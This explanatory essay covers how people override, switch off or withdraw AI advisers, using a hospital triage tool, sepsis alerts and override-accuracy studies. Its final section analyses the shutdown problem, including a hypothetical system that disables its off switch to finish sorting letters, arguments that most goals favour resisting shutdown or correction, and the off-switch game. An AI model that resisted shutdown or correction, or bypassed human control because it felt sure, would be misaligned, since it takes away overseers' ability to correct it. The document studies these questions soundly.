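# Off switches, overrides and periodic disengagement for AI advisers

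## What it means to switch off, override or withhold an AI adviser

An AI adviser is a system that recommends a judgement or an action, which a person may accept or reject. Its user may be a loan officer, a doctor choosing a drug, or a triage nurse in an emergency department. An autonomous system acts without a person approving each step. Regulators, professional bodies and engineers often ask that people keep the power to overrule an adviser, switch it off, or take it out of service altogether. Different people hold these powers, and using any of them leaves somebody to do work that the adviser was doing.

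Hospital triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, is a good example. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied an adviser in three emergency departments of one American health system. The software uses what staff routinely record on arrival (age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems) to estimate the chances of three outcomes: in-hospital death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission. If the chance of death, intensive care or surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise it uses the chance of admission to help choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a reason in ordinary language, and may enter that level or a different one. The level entered affects how long the patient waits. Staff see the most urgent patients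 at once and commonly send the least urgent to a fast track, while patients in the middle tend to wait longer. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting a similar tool in 2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*.

### When an adviser becomes autonomous in effect

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, ranks automation on a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the system offers no help. The triage adviser is three levels higher, where the system suggests one alternative. At the next level, the system carries out an action once the user approves it, and at the level after that, the user has a limited time to veto the action before the system acts. At the highest level, the system acts with no human intervention.

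Now suppose the triage nurse accepts every recommendation. The software is the same and she may still enter a different triage level, but each patient's place in the queue depends on the software alone. Someone reading the department's records could not distinguish this department from one at the top of the ladder.

A nurse who accepts a triage system's recommendations has not necessarily stopped thinking, since she may check each case and agree. A rough test is to compare how often nurses reject the recommendations with how often experts disagree with such systems. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites studies from Canada and Australia in which triage systems and expert nurses agreed in 76% to 92% of assessments. At those rates, an expert judging alone would have picked a different level for between 8 and 24 patients in every hundred. The expert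 would not always have been right, and the rate will vary with the tool and the hospital. Still, if nurses in a department reject almost nothing, many of them have probably stopped forming their own view.

The same FAA chapter advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option. A hospital can choose software that follows this advice and still end up with triage that is autonomous in effect, because the level of automation depends partly on what the nurses do.

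### Supervisory control

Engineers have studied how people watch a machine and step in when needed, which they call supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines it as setting the initial conditions for a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer closes a control loop. A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring and acting, like the one a thermostat uses to hold a room at one temperature. According to the report, the key feature of supervisory control is a computer between the operator and the process, "akin to a knowledgeable human staff member".

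A triage adviser does not quite meet the strict definition, because the nurse closes the loop by entering a level, and nothing happens to the patient until she does. Once she accepts every recommendation, entering the level is a formality and she has become a supervisor, even if no one has told her so or trained her for it.

In *Automation*, Sheridan divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Overriding an adviser and switching it off are both interventions, and they depend on earlier monitoring and diagnosis. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* makes the same point about the operator, who must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs help. In a hospital, different people perform these functions. The software's maker and the hospital's managers do most of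 the planning and programming, while the nurse does the monitoring, usually with many patients waiting.

### Five ways of stopping

The table shows how five ways of stopping an AI adviser apply to the triage adviser. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, here the hospital, and the developer is the company that makes it.

| | Who holds the control | What stops | For how long | What takes over |
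|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The nurse | One recommendation | One patient's triage | The level the nurse chooses |
| Off switch | The nurse, a senior nurse or the hospital, depending on the design | All recommendations on the screens the switch covers | Until somebody turns the adviser on again | Triage by nurses alone |
| Withdrawal | The hospital, the developer or a public authority | The adviser, for every nurse | Until the same body reverses its decision, or for good | The earlier procedure, or another tool |
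| Periodic disengagement | The hospital, by timetable | All recommendations, though nothing is wrong | A planned spell, such as one shift a week | Nurses, who do the whole task themselves |
| Selective advice | The developer who writes the rule, or a hospital that can adjust it | Recommendations for some patients | As long as the patient's case falls under the rule | The nurse, for that patient |

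A person overrides an AI adviser when they reject or reverse one of its outputs but leave the system on. This corrects only that output. If the adviser regularly underestimates how serious one kind of chest pain is, an override protects one patient, but the fault remains and the next patient's nurse has to catch it too.

An off switch is any control that lets a person stop the system. Withdrawal is a decision by a deployer, developer or public authority to take a system out of service for all its users. A hospital may use an off switch to carry out a withdrawal, but the decision must come from somebody entitled to make it.

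Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them. The model, a vendor's tool, flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% in the third week before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the third week after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, but they note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. So a hospital can have reason to withdraw an adviser without proof that its advice is wrong. A withdrawal may also be permanent. *System-level Product Design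 Patterns*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, provides for abandoning a system that no longer meets its requirements.

Periodic disengagement means switching the adviser off at planned intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, so that people do the task themselves. A hospital might run every Tuesday night shift without the triage adviser, to keep its nurses in practice and see how they manage. The timetable distinguishes this from adaptive automation, which the FAA chapter defines as shifting tasks between user and machine in real time as the demands of the situation change.

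Selective advice, also called abstention, means that the adviser stays on but gives no recommendation in some cases. The triage tool might show no level when a patient's risk is close to a threshold or when vital signs are missing. The display has to make clear to the nurse whether an empty box means that the software has abstained, has crashed, or has found nothing to worry about.

### A switch in the user's hands

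Software engineers have documented the user-operated off switch as a design pattern, which *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes as a reusable solution to a problem that commonly occurs in a given context. The catalogue draws its patterns from 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners.

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* sets out the pattern. The designer does not decide once and for all where the system will use AI; the user or operator decides while the system is running, by turning the AI component on or off. Around this switch the pattern places several other parts:

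- a human expert who approves or overrides decisions in critical situations;
- a mechanism that returns the system to its state before a decision took effect;
- a guard that lets the AI component run only under conditions fixed in advance;
- a channel for questions, complaints and reports of near misses.

In triage, the switch would be a button that clears the recommendation panel, and the guard could limit the adviser to adult patients if the developer had trained it only on adults. The mechanism for going back is harder to apply here, because software can restore a patient's old triage level but cannot undo two hours spent in the wrong queue.

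CSIRO lists increased trust among the benefits, because users can turn off a component they distrust. That is plausible, though the added trust could do harm if it leads people to check less. CSIRO also notes that performance with the AI off depends heavily on the quality of the non-AI parts, and that repeated switching may harm a system working in real time. The known uses it lists are Tesla's driver assistance, Waymo's cars and a Baidu minibus, all of which move a vehicle rather than only give advice. *Stop and takeover*, a similar pattern from the design studio Projects by IF, adds an option to "snooze" a feature and suggests that employers will need such controls to keep staff in practice. It also warns that the moment of takeover can itself create risk.

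### Four conditions for protection

An off switch protects a patient only if it works, the system does not obstruct its use, the person notices when to use it, and the task can continue without the system.

A control can be unavailable because nobody built it or because the user has no authority to use it. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* reports a winter 2024 survey by an American nurses' union of 2,300 of its members, in which 29% said they could not override the software when they disagreed with its determinations. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reports that, among nurses in hospitals that use an algorithm to predict patient outcomes, 40% said they could not override the prediction. The union surveyed its own members and campaigns on the issue, so these shares may not hold for nurses in general. They still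 show that some hospitals use "advisers" whose recommendations are in effect instructions, because the user cannot reject them.

Obstruction is unlikely with the triage tool, which produces a number from 1 to 5 and has no means of protecting itself. A badly designed form could still prevent users from saving any level except the recommended one. Under a rule in the FAA chapter, automation should not be able to veto a user's actions without leaving a way around the veto, unless the user has too little time to decide. Obstruction is a greater worry with a system that pursues goals and can act on the computers around it, because being switched off may prevent it from achieving those goals.

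Human oversight of an AI adviser tends to fail because people don't notice that something is wrong. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than is needed to catch its failures, as when a nurse accepts a level 4 without looking at the patient. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or its silence, against other available evidence, as when a nurse sees a grey, sweating patient but enters level 4 because the screen shows it. Experiments have measured both tendencies. The problem the Michigan nurses faced was comparatively easy to notice because it involved a flood of alerts. Users would get no such signal from an adviser that began to underrate sick patients.

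Continuing to work without a system requires a fallback, meaning the people, procedures or simpler systems that take over when it is off. In triage, the fallback is mostly the nurses' unaided performance, or how well they do the task with the adviser off. Skill loss, also called deskilling, is a decline in unaided performance after relying on the system. The FAA chapter requires that systems not depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has worn down, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or work manually when the automation fails.

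Working without an adviser depends on workload as well as skill. In the study by Levin and colleagues, several of whom work for the group that makes the tool, the three departments took in 89,259 visits in the 180 days after the adviser arrived, up from 81,464 in the 180 days before, with no added space or staff. Nurses who had to triage unaided would now face the larger number. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, it is uncertain how much of the extra capacity would be lost without the adviser. After adjusting for other causes, Levin and colleagues attributed a 5% cut in the median length of stay to the tool.

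These conditions can fail together. A nurse whose own judgement has weakened is less likely to notice a wrong recommendation and less able to do the work once the adviser is off.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a hospital lets a nurse reject any of an AI tool's recommendations but requires her to justify each rejection in writing. By definition, the tool is still an adviser and the nurse still has an override. But agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes several minutes when patients are waiting. She will probably take the time if she would have chosen level 2 and the tool recommends level 4. If the choice is between levels 3 and 4, she may accept the recommendation, and many small errors will go uncorrected. The hospital does need written reasons to discover whether the adviser keeps making the same mistake. It could get them without making agreement the easier choice by asking for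 a one-line reason, or by requiring written reasons for a random sample of both acceptances and rejections. Comparing the acceptance rate before and after the rule was introduced would help to show whether the override still worked in practice.

When a nurse needs permission to override an AI adviser, the override belongs to the doctor or supervisor who can grant it, and the nurse can only request it. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) relays a Wall Street Journal account that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center could not question the Epic Sepsis Model's results without a doctor's approval. MeriTalk quotes a complaint about nurses who must ask a supervisor "three floors away". Until the doctor or supervisor responds, the output is an order for the nurse. Fear of punishment can have much the same effect. A California bill that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences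 (2026) discussed would bar employers from retaliating against health workers solely for overriding such a system or for relying on it.

The other hard case is an adviser that only its vendor can stop. It has an off switch, but the hospital does not control that switch. Nurses can still override the adviser, and managers can tell everyone to ignore the panel, but this is a weak substitute because the recommendations stay on the screen, where automation bias can still lead staff to follow them. Michigan was in a better position in 2020 because the hospital could pause the alerts itself, even though the model was a vendor's. Wong and colleagues regard the ability to assess and disable alerts rapidly as a responsibility of health systems that use them.

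A vendor's switch can be useful because a vendor with many customers may spot a fault that no single hospital has enough patients to detect, and can then stop the tool everywhere at once. But the vendor loses money or reputation by doing so, and it does not know how busy a given hospital is or whether enough nurses are on duty to triage without the adviser. A vendor acting in good faith could therefore switch off the system when the hospital has no working fallback. For the hospital, the first condition fails when it wants to stop the adviser and cannot, and the fourth may fail when the vendor stops it without warning. Giving the hospital its own switch would solve only the first problem. The second requires notice from the vendor and nurses who can still triage on their own.

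## Why users are given the power to overrule an adviser

The usual argument for letting people overrule an AI adviser has three premises:

1. The adviser will sometimes err in ways its designers did not foresee.
2. The user sometimes knows things that the adviser does not.
3. Some of the adviser's errors are serious enough to be worth catching.

Therefore, the argument goes, the user should be able to overrule the adviser.

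An adviser will almost certainly make errors that its developer did not foresee. The triage software works from a few facts about each patient. Its developer can test it on thousands of past patients, but the next one may be unlike any of them, or a clerk may have entered another patient's blood pressure.

The nurse's extra knowledge comes mostly from being in the room. She can see that a patient is grey and sweating, or hear from a daughter that her father never complains. People also reason differently from software when both have the same facts. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which professionals and AI systems made systematically different errors, so each could make up for some of the other's. The study used written case descriptions, and it is not yet known whether the result carries over to real patients.

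Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* objects that if anyone could systematically predict when the human should prevail, they could improve the algorithm instead. That is a fair point about information that a hospital can record. It could add a box for skin colour to the triage form, and the developer could retrain the software on it. Until then, only the nurse can bring that information into the decision, and some of what she notices is too rare for any developer to collect enough examples. The objection is stronger against a nurse who overrules the software on a hunch and can't say what she saw.

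Assigning a sprained wrist triage level 3 instead of level 4 matters little, but sending a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room may kill them.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs something more, namely that users will overrule the adviser in roughly the right cases. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recall the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have deleted every one of them. People miss such errors partly because the output sounds plausible and they have little time to check it. They can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. (The argument also assumes that the system will not resist being overruled.)

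### Responsibility and the patient's own choice

Two other reasons for an override have little to do with accuracy, and the first is responsibility. A nurse who enters a triage level may have to answer for it to her employer, her professional regulator or a court, and it would be unfair to blame her for a level she had no power to change. A hospital that wants a particular person to answer for each decision therefore has to give that person the power to make it.

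A hospital can also abuse this arrangement by giving the nurse an override but no time to use it, then blaming her when the software is wrong. Little research shows how often this happens. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them.

The other reason is the autonomy of the person advised, who is often not the person using the system. Suppose software correctly identifies the cancer drug that offers the longest survival and recommends it, but the patient would rather have a shorter life with fewer side effects. Rajiva Gupta, a physician, writes in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that automating diagnosis cannot settle whether a treatment is affordable or even wanted. The doctor would need an override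 to act on the patient's choice even if the software never made a mistake.

This supports the power to overrule an adviser only on choices that belong to the patient. A patient's place in the triage queue isn't really one of them, since moving him up makes other people wait.

### Willingness to use the system

People may refuse to use an adviser they cannot overrule. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it is imperfect, even when it does better than people. They asked participants to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a standardised mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could choose whether their bonus depended on their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and more accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. They knew that the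 model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first two experiments, the researchers varied how far people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Experiment | Changes allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 288 people in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| 2: 816 people online | None | 47% |
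| | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

A little control was enough to make people more willing to use the model. Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model, and those who chose it did not use their full allowance. In both experiments, people who could not change the forecasts made larger errors on average, because more of them had rejected the model and relied on their own judgment. In a further study, allowing small changes raised the share of people choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, so the effect is not limited to algorithms.

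The third experiment, with 818 people online, had two rounds of ten forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a method for the first round, told them how they had done, and let them choose a method for the second. In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on their own forecasts, about 20.3 for those who could change the model's forecasts freely, and 17.9 for those who could change them by at most 10. People who used the model's forecasts unchanged had an average error of 18.2, which was not significantly different from 17.9. Because participants chose their own methods in this round, the groups may have differed in other ways. The first round is better evidence because the methods were assigned at random. In that round, people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged did significantly better than those who could change them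 freely.

The override got people to use a better forecaster, but they often made its forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that organisations may have to accept somewhat worse forecasts in exchange for wider use of the model. They add that larger changes may help when people have important information that the model lacks.

It is unclear how general this reluctance is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Experience with the algorithm may explain some of the disagreement. In earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but turned away from it after seeing it err. Nurses who use a triage tool every day will see it make mistakes, so they may become reluctant too.

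The override needed to make people willing to use a tool differs from the one needed for safety. Letting nurses move a patient up or down by one level may be enough to get them to use the tool, but a nurse whose patient collapses after the software has recommended level 5 needs to be able to enter level 1. Willingness is also a weaker reason for an override where a hospital requires its staff to use the tool, although staff who dislike it may find ways around it.

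### When overrides improve accuracy

Suppose a nurse has two options, "urgent" and "can wait", and one of them is right for each patient. Let *e* be the share of the adviser's outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the nurse overrules, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she overrules. With only two options, rejecting a wrong output always produces the right answer, and rejecting a correct output always produces a wrong one. Her overrides therefore correct *e·s* of all cases and spoil (1 − *e*)*·f* of them. Compared with following the adviser every time, accuracy changes by

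*e·s* − (1 − *e*)*·f*

Say the nurse catches half of the adviser's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct outputs, so that *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| Adviser's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | +0.5 percentage points |
| 2% | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | −3.9 percentage points |

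The nurse is equally good in both rows. With the better adviser, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly reject, so her overrides lower accuracy from 98% to 94.1%. They break even when the adviser's error rate is *e* = *f*/(*s* + *f*), about 9% here. To break even with the adviser that errs 2% of the time, she would have to wrongly reject only about 1% of its correct outputs while still catching half of its errors.

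Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and co-author of a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, makes the same point in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). He says that the better AI gets, the more likely it is that a doctor who departs from its advice is making a mistake rather than catching one. In the example, 50 of the nurse's 95 overrides are right with the weaker adviser, but only 10 of 59 are right with the stronger one.

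*s* and *f* will probably change as the adviser improves. A nurse who comes to trust it may overrule it less often, whether it is right or wrong, and so spoil fewer correct outputs but let more errors through. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. With five triage levels, overruling helps less because she can replace one wrong level with another, so *s* should count only the errors she corrects.

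All this complicates using nurses' rejection rate as a rough test of whether they still form their own view. They may reject almost nothing because the adviser is very good and they have learned to accept its advice. To find out, the hospital needs experts to review a sample of accepted and rejected cases and estimate *s* and *f*.

### When some errors cost more than others

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If each adviser error that the nurse corrects would have done harm *M*, and each correct output she spoils does harm *W*, the benefit of her overrides is

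*e·s·M* − (1 − *e*)*·f·W*

With the adviser that errs 2% of the time, she corrects 10 errors and spoils 49 correct outputs per 1,000 patients. Her overrides therefore do more good than harm if *M* is more than 4.9 times *W*.

Overrides can have very different consequences in two cases with identical accuracy figures. If the adviser errs only by marking urgent patients "can wait", and the nurse's mistaken overrides only move up patients who could have waited, she rescues 10 urgent patients and moves up 49 others needlessly. Most hospitals would accept that even though accuracy falls. If instead the adviser errs only by marking patients "urgent" when they could wait, and the nurse's mistaken overrides send urgent patients to the waiting room, she saves 10 people an unnecessary rush and leaves 49 urgent patients waiting.

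A hospital could therefore let nurses raise a patient's urgency freely, but ask that a colleague confirm any decision to lower it. But the more patients a department treats as urgent, the longer the truly urgent ones wait.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings bear directly on overrides. The paper measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.

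People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was better alone. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and others that shows how much results can depend on the people using an AI. Participants did two tasks with help from an AI that was 73% accurate on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, 17 points above the AI alone. Since the AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, the difference must come from what people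 did with its outputs. Participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds to score 90%. On the reviews, they must have replaced at least 5% of its correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its errors.

The same three researchers have since built an automated review of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work only on a small scale.

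Medical studies suggest the same, with less certainty. Gupta's column in the Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI. He does not name the analysis, which appears to be *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. Clinicians with a language model gained 4.9 points on a combined score for diagnosis and management. But this estimate came from two studies, and the predicted range for a new setting runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

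*First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that physicians with an AI assistant scored below the best language models working alone. The transcripts show that the physicians left many of the assistant's sound recommendations out of their answers. If they had added all of them to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant. The physicians knew some things that the assistant had missed, but they lost more by ignoring its good advice than they gained from that knowledge.

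Two features of these experiments may make overrides look worse than they are in practice. First, the experiments judge overrides against whichever did better, the person or the AI. A researcher can see that afterwards, but a hospital choosing a triage tool may not know which will do better on its own patients. Second, participants may have had little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 result and attributed its pessimistic finding to experimental designs that gave too little attention to learning. A nurse who finds out what happened to her patients could learn where the software tends to fail, which would raise *s* and lower *f*, but without that feedback a year of practice may not help much.

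Emanuel and his co-authors go further. They think it probable, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), that AI alone will soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. They cite a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for physicians using it. But nearly all of their evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven", Chief Healthcare Executive reports. Better answers may not make patients healthier, either. Gupta mentions a Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

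### Rare disasters

Average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people involved even when AI is more accurate on average, if people reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors.

The pooled data cannot show whether people catch an adviser's rare, disastrous errors. Some of the experiments tested accuracy on as few as 15 images, and others on as many as 500. If an adviser makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 cases, a test of 500 cases has about a 5% chance of including one. People may be good at catching these errors, since a gross error is easier to notice than a subtle one, but they may also have stopped checking after thousands of correct outputs.

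Suppose the adviser that errs 2% of the time makes one disastrous error in every 10,000 patients, and the nurse has an even chance of catching it. For every 10,000 patients, her overrides result in about 390 fewer correct decisions overall and prevent half a disaster on average. They are worth having if a disaster is more than about 780 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. A death may well be that much worse than an extra hour in the waiting room, but a missed fracture probably isn't. This calculation assumes that none of the nurse's own mistakes is a disaster, though some could be.

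An adviser's accuracy does not settle who should answer for a decision. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, responded to the JAMA essay by arguing that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Responsibility could in principle move to the hospital or the developer, and an accurate enough adviser would be a reason to move it. But regulation and liability are currently based on human supervision, according to epocrates. As long as they are, a nurse who must answer for a triage level should be able to change it, even if her overrides make her department's average decision slightly worse.

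## Whether a system has reason to let itself be switched off

The case for overrides assumed that the system would not interfere with them. That assumption is safe for the triage software, but less safe for a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, note that programmers can easily make a simple system stop at the press of a button. The problem arises when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, persuading its programmers not to press the button, or building a successor that has no button.

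### Why a fixed goal favours staying on

A system can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a hospital has an autonomous system that must sort 1,000 referral letters by morning, and it ranks its plans by the expected number of letters finished. There is a 20% chance that a manager will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected number is 800. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as sorting ten letters, the expected number is 990. Its "reason" to disable the switch is only that plans in which it keeps running score higher.

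Philosophers call such a reason instrumental, because staying on is a means to other ends, and to a great many of them. The same reasoning applies to changing the system's goal. Soares and colleagues point out that a system pursuing the wrong goal has a reason to stop its programmers from correcting it, even if it knows they intended a different one, because the correction would set back the goal it has.

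The argument depends on what else the system values. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have many goals, and that respecting people's wishes may be one of them. If the letter-sorting system considered defying a manager as bad as losing 500 letters, it would leave the switch alone. Thorstad mainly disputes the use of this argument to show that AI could end humanity, which would require systems to resist being stopped even when continuing would be catastrophic. But his point about mixed goals applies equally in a hospital.

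Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár consider a system in a situation unlike any in its training. They assume that it is equally likely to have learned any set of values that would have produced the right behaviour in training. If shutting down is best under one of these sets, another set can be made by swapping the value of being off with the value of a state that the system could keep returning to. The new set fits the training equally well, and it favours staying on if the system gives enough weight to the future. When there are many such states, only a small minority of the sets favour shutdown.

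Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because its training included no albino snakes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier work by Turner and colleagues. It argues that we can infer little about how a system will behave with the goal it has from facts about most of the goals it might have had. These objections seem right, but they don't rule out the letter-sorting example, since a designer could build a system that counts letters and nothing else.

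### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, changed the goal. Their robot tries to do what is best for a particular person, but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to her. She knows *U*, and the robot has only a probability for each value that *U* might take. Writing E[ ] for an average weighted by those probabilities, the robot has three choices:

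| Choice | What happens | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The robot carries out the action without giving her a chance to stop it | E[*U*] |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Defer | The robot proposes the action, and she permits it or switches the robot off | E[max(*U*, 0)], if she permits it only when *U* is positive |

If the person is rational in this sense, deferring is never worse than the other two choices. The larger of *U* and 0 is always at least *U* and at least 0, so the expected value of deferring, E[max(*U*, 0)], is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both other choices.

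If the action's utility *U* is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise, acting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 higher, because the human permits the action when it would help and stops it when it would do harm.

The gain comes entirely from the information in her decision. Suppose that lightning, which strikes independently of *U*, were as likely to switch the robot off as to spare it. Deferring would then be worth 0.5, compared with 1 for acting, so the robot would do better to act. This distinguishes the robot from the letter-sorting system, for which being switched off by a manager is no different from losing power.

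### When the person makes mistakes

If she makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 7(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 7 − 13*q*. This is better than acting when *q* is below 6/13, about 0.46, so the robot would defer even to someone who is right only slightly more than half the time.

The picture changes as the robot grows surer that the action is good:

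| Probability that *U* is +10 | Worth of acting | Worth of deferring | Deferring wins if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 − 13*q* | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*q* | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*q* | 0.020 |

The robot in the second row has reason to defer to a person who errs 5% of the time, but the robot in the third row does not. The surer a robot is, the less human error it takes to make deferring a bad choice by its own estimate.

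If the robot is right to be 99% sure, bypassing her will leave her better off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is a robot that is 99% sure when it should be 70% sure, because it would also bypass her but leave her worse off on average.

Real people make more mistakes when little is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the chance that she permits the action at 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. At β = 10, she permits the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. In the first row of the table, deferring to her is then worth 4.4 and acting is worth 1. In the second row, deferring is worth 6.8, so the robot would do better to act, which is worth 8.5.

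They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices is

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is how steeply her chance of permitting the action rises with *U*, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when she is more responsive to what is at stake. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were random.

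Making a robot less sure than its evidence warrants makes it less useful, because it keeps asking about things it could have settled itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

### Wrongful stops and missed errors

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of human error. They showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each of those two cases. Deferring is better than acting when the expected harm prevented by the person stopping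 bad actions exceeds the expected benefit lost by their stopping good ones. The robot makes this calculation in the game, but a hospital could use the same one to decide whether a nurse's overrides are worth having.

A single error rate doesn't distinguish between stopping good actions and letting bad ones through. If the person wrongly stops 10% of good actions, she has to catch only 12% of the bad ones for deferring to be the better choice for the robot that is 70% sure. For the robot that is 95% sure, she has to catch more than 95% of them.

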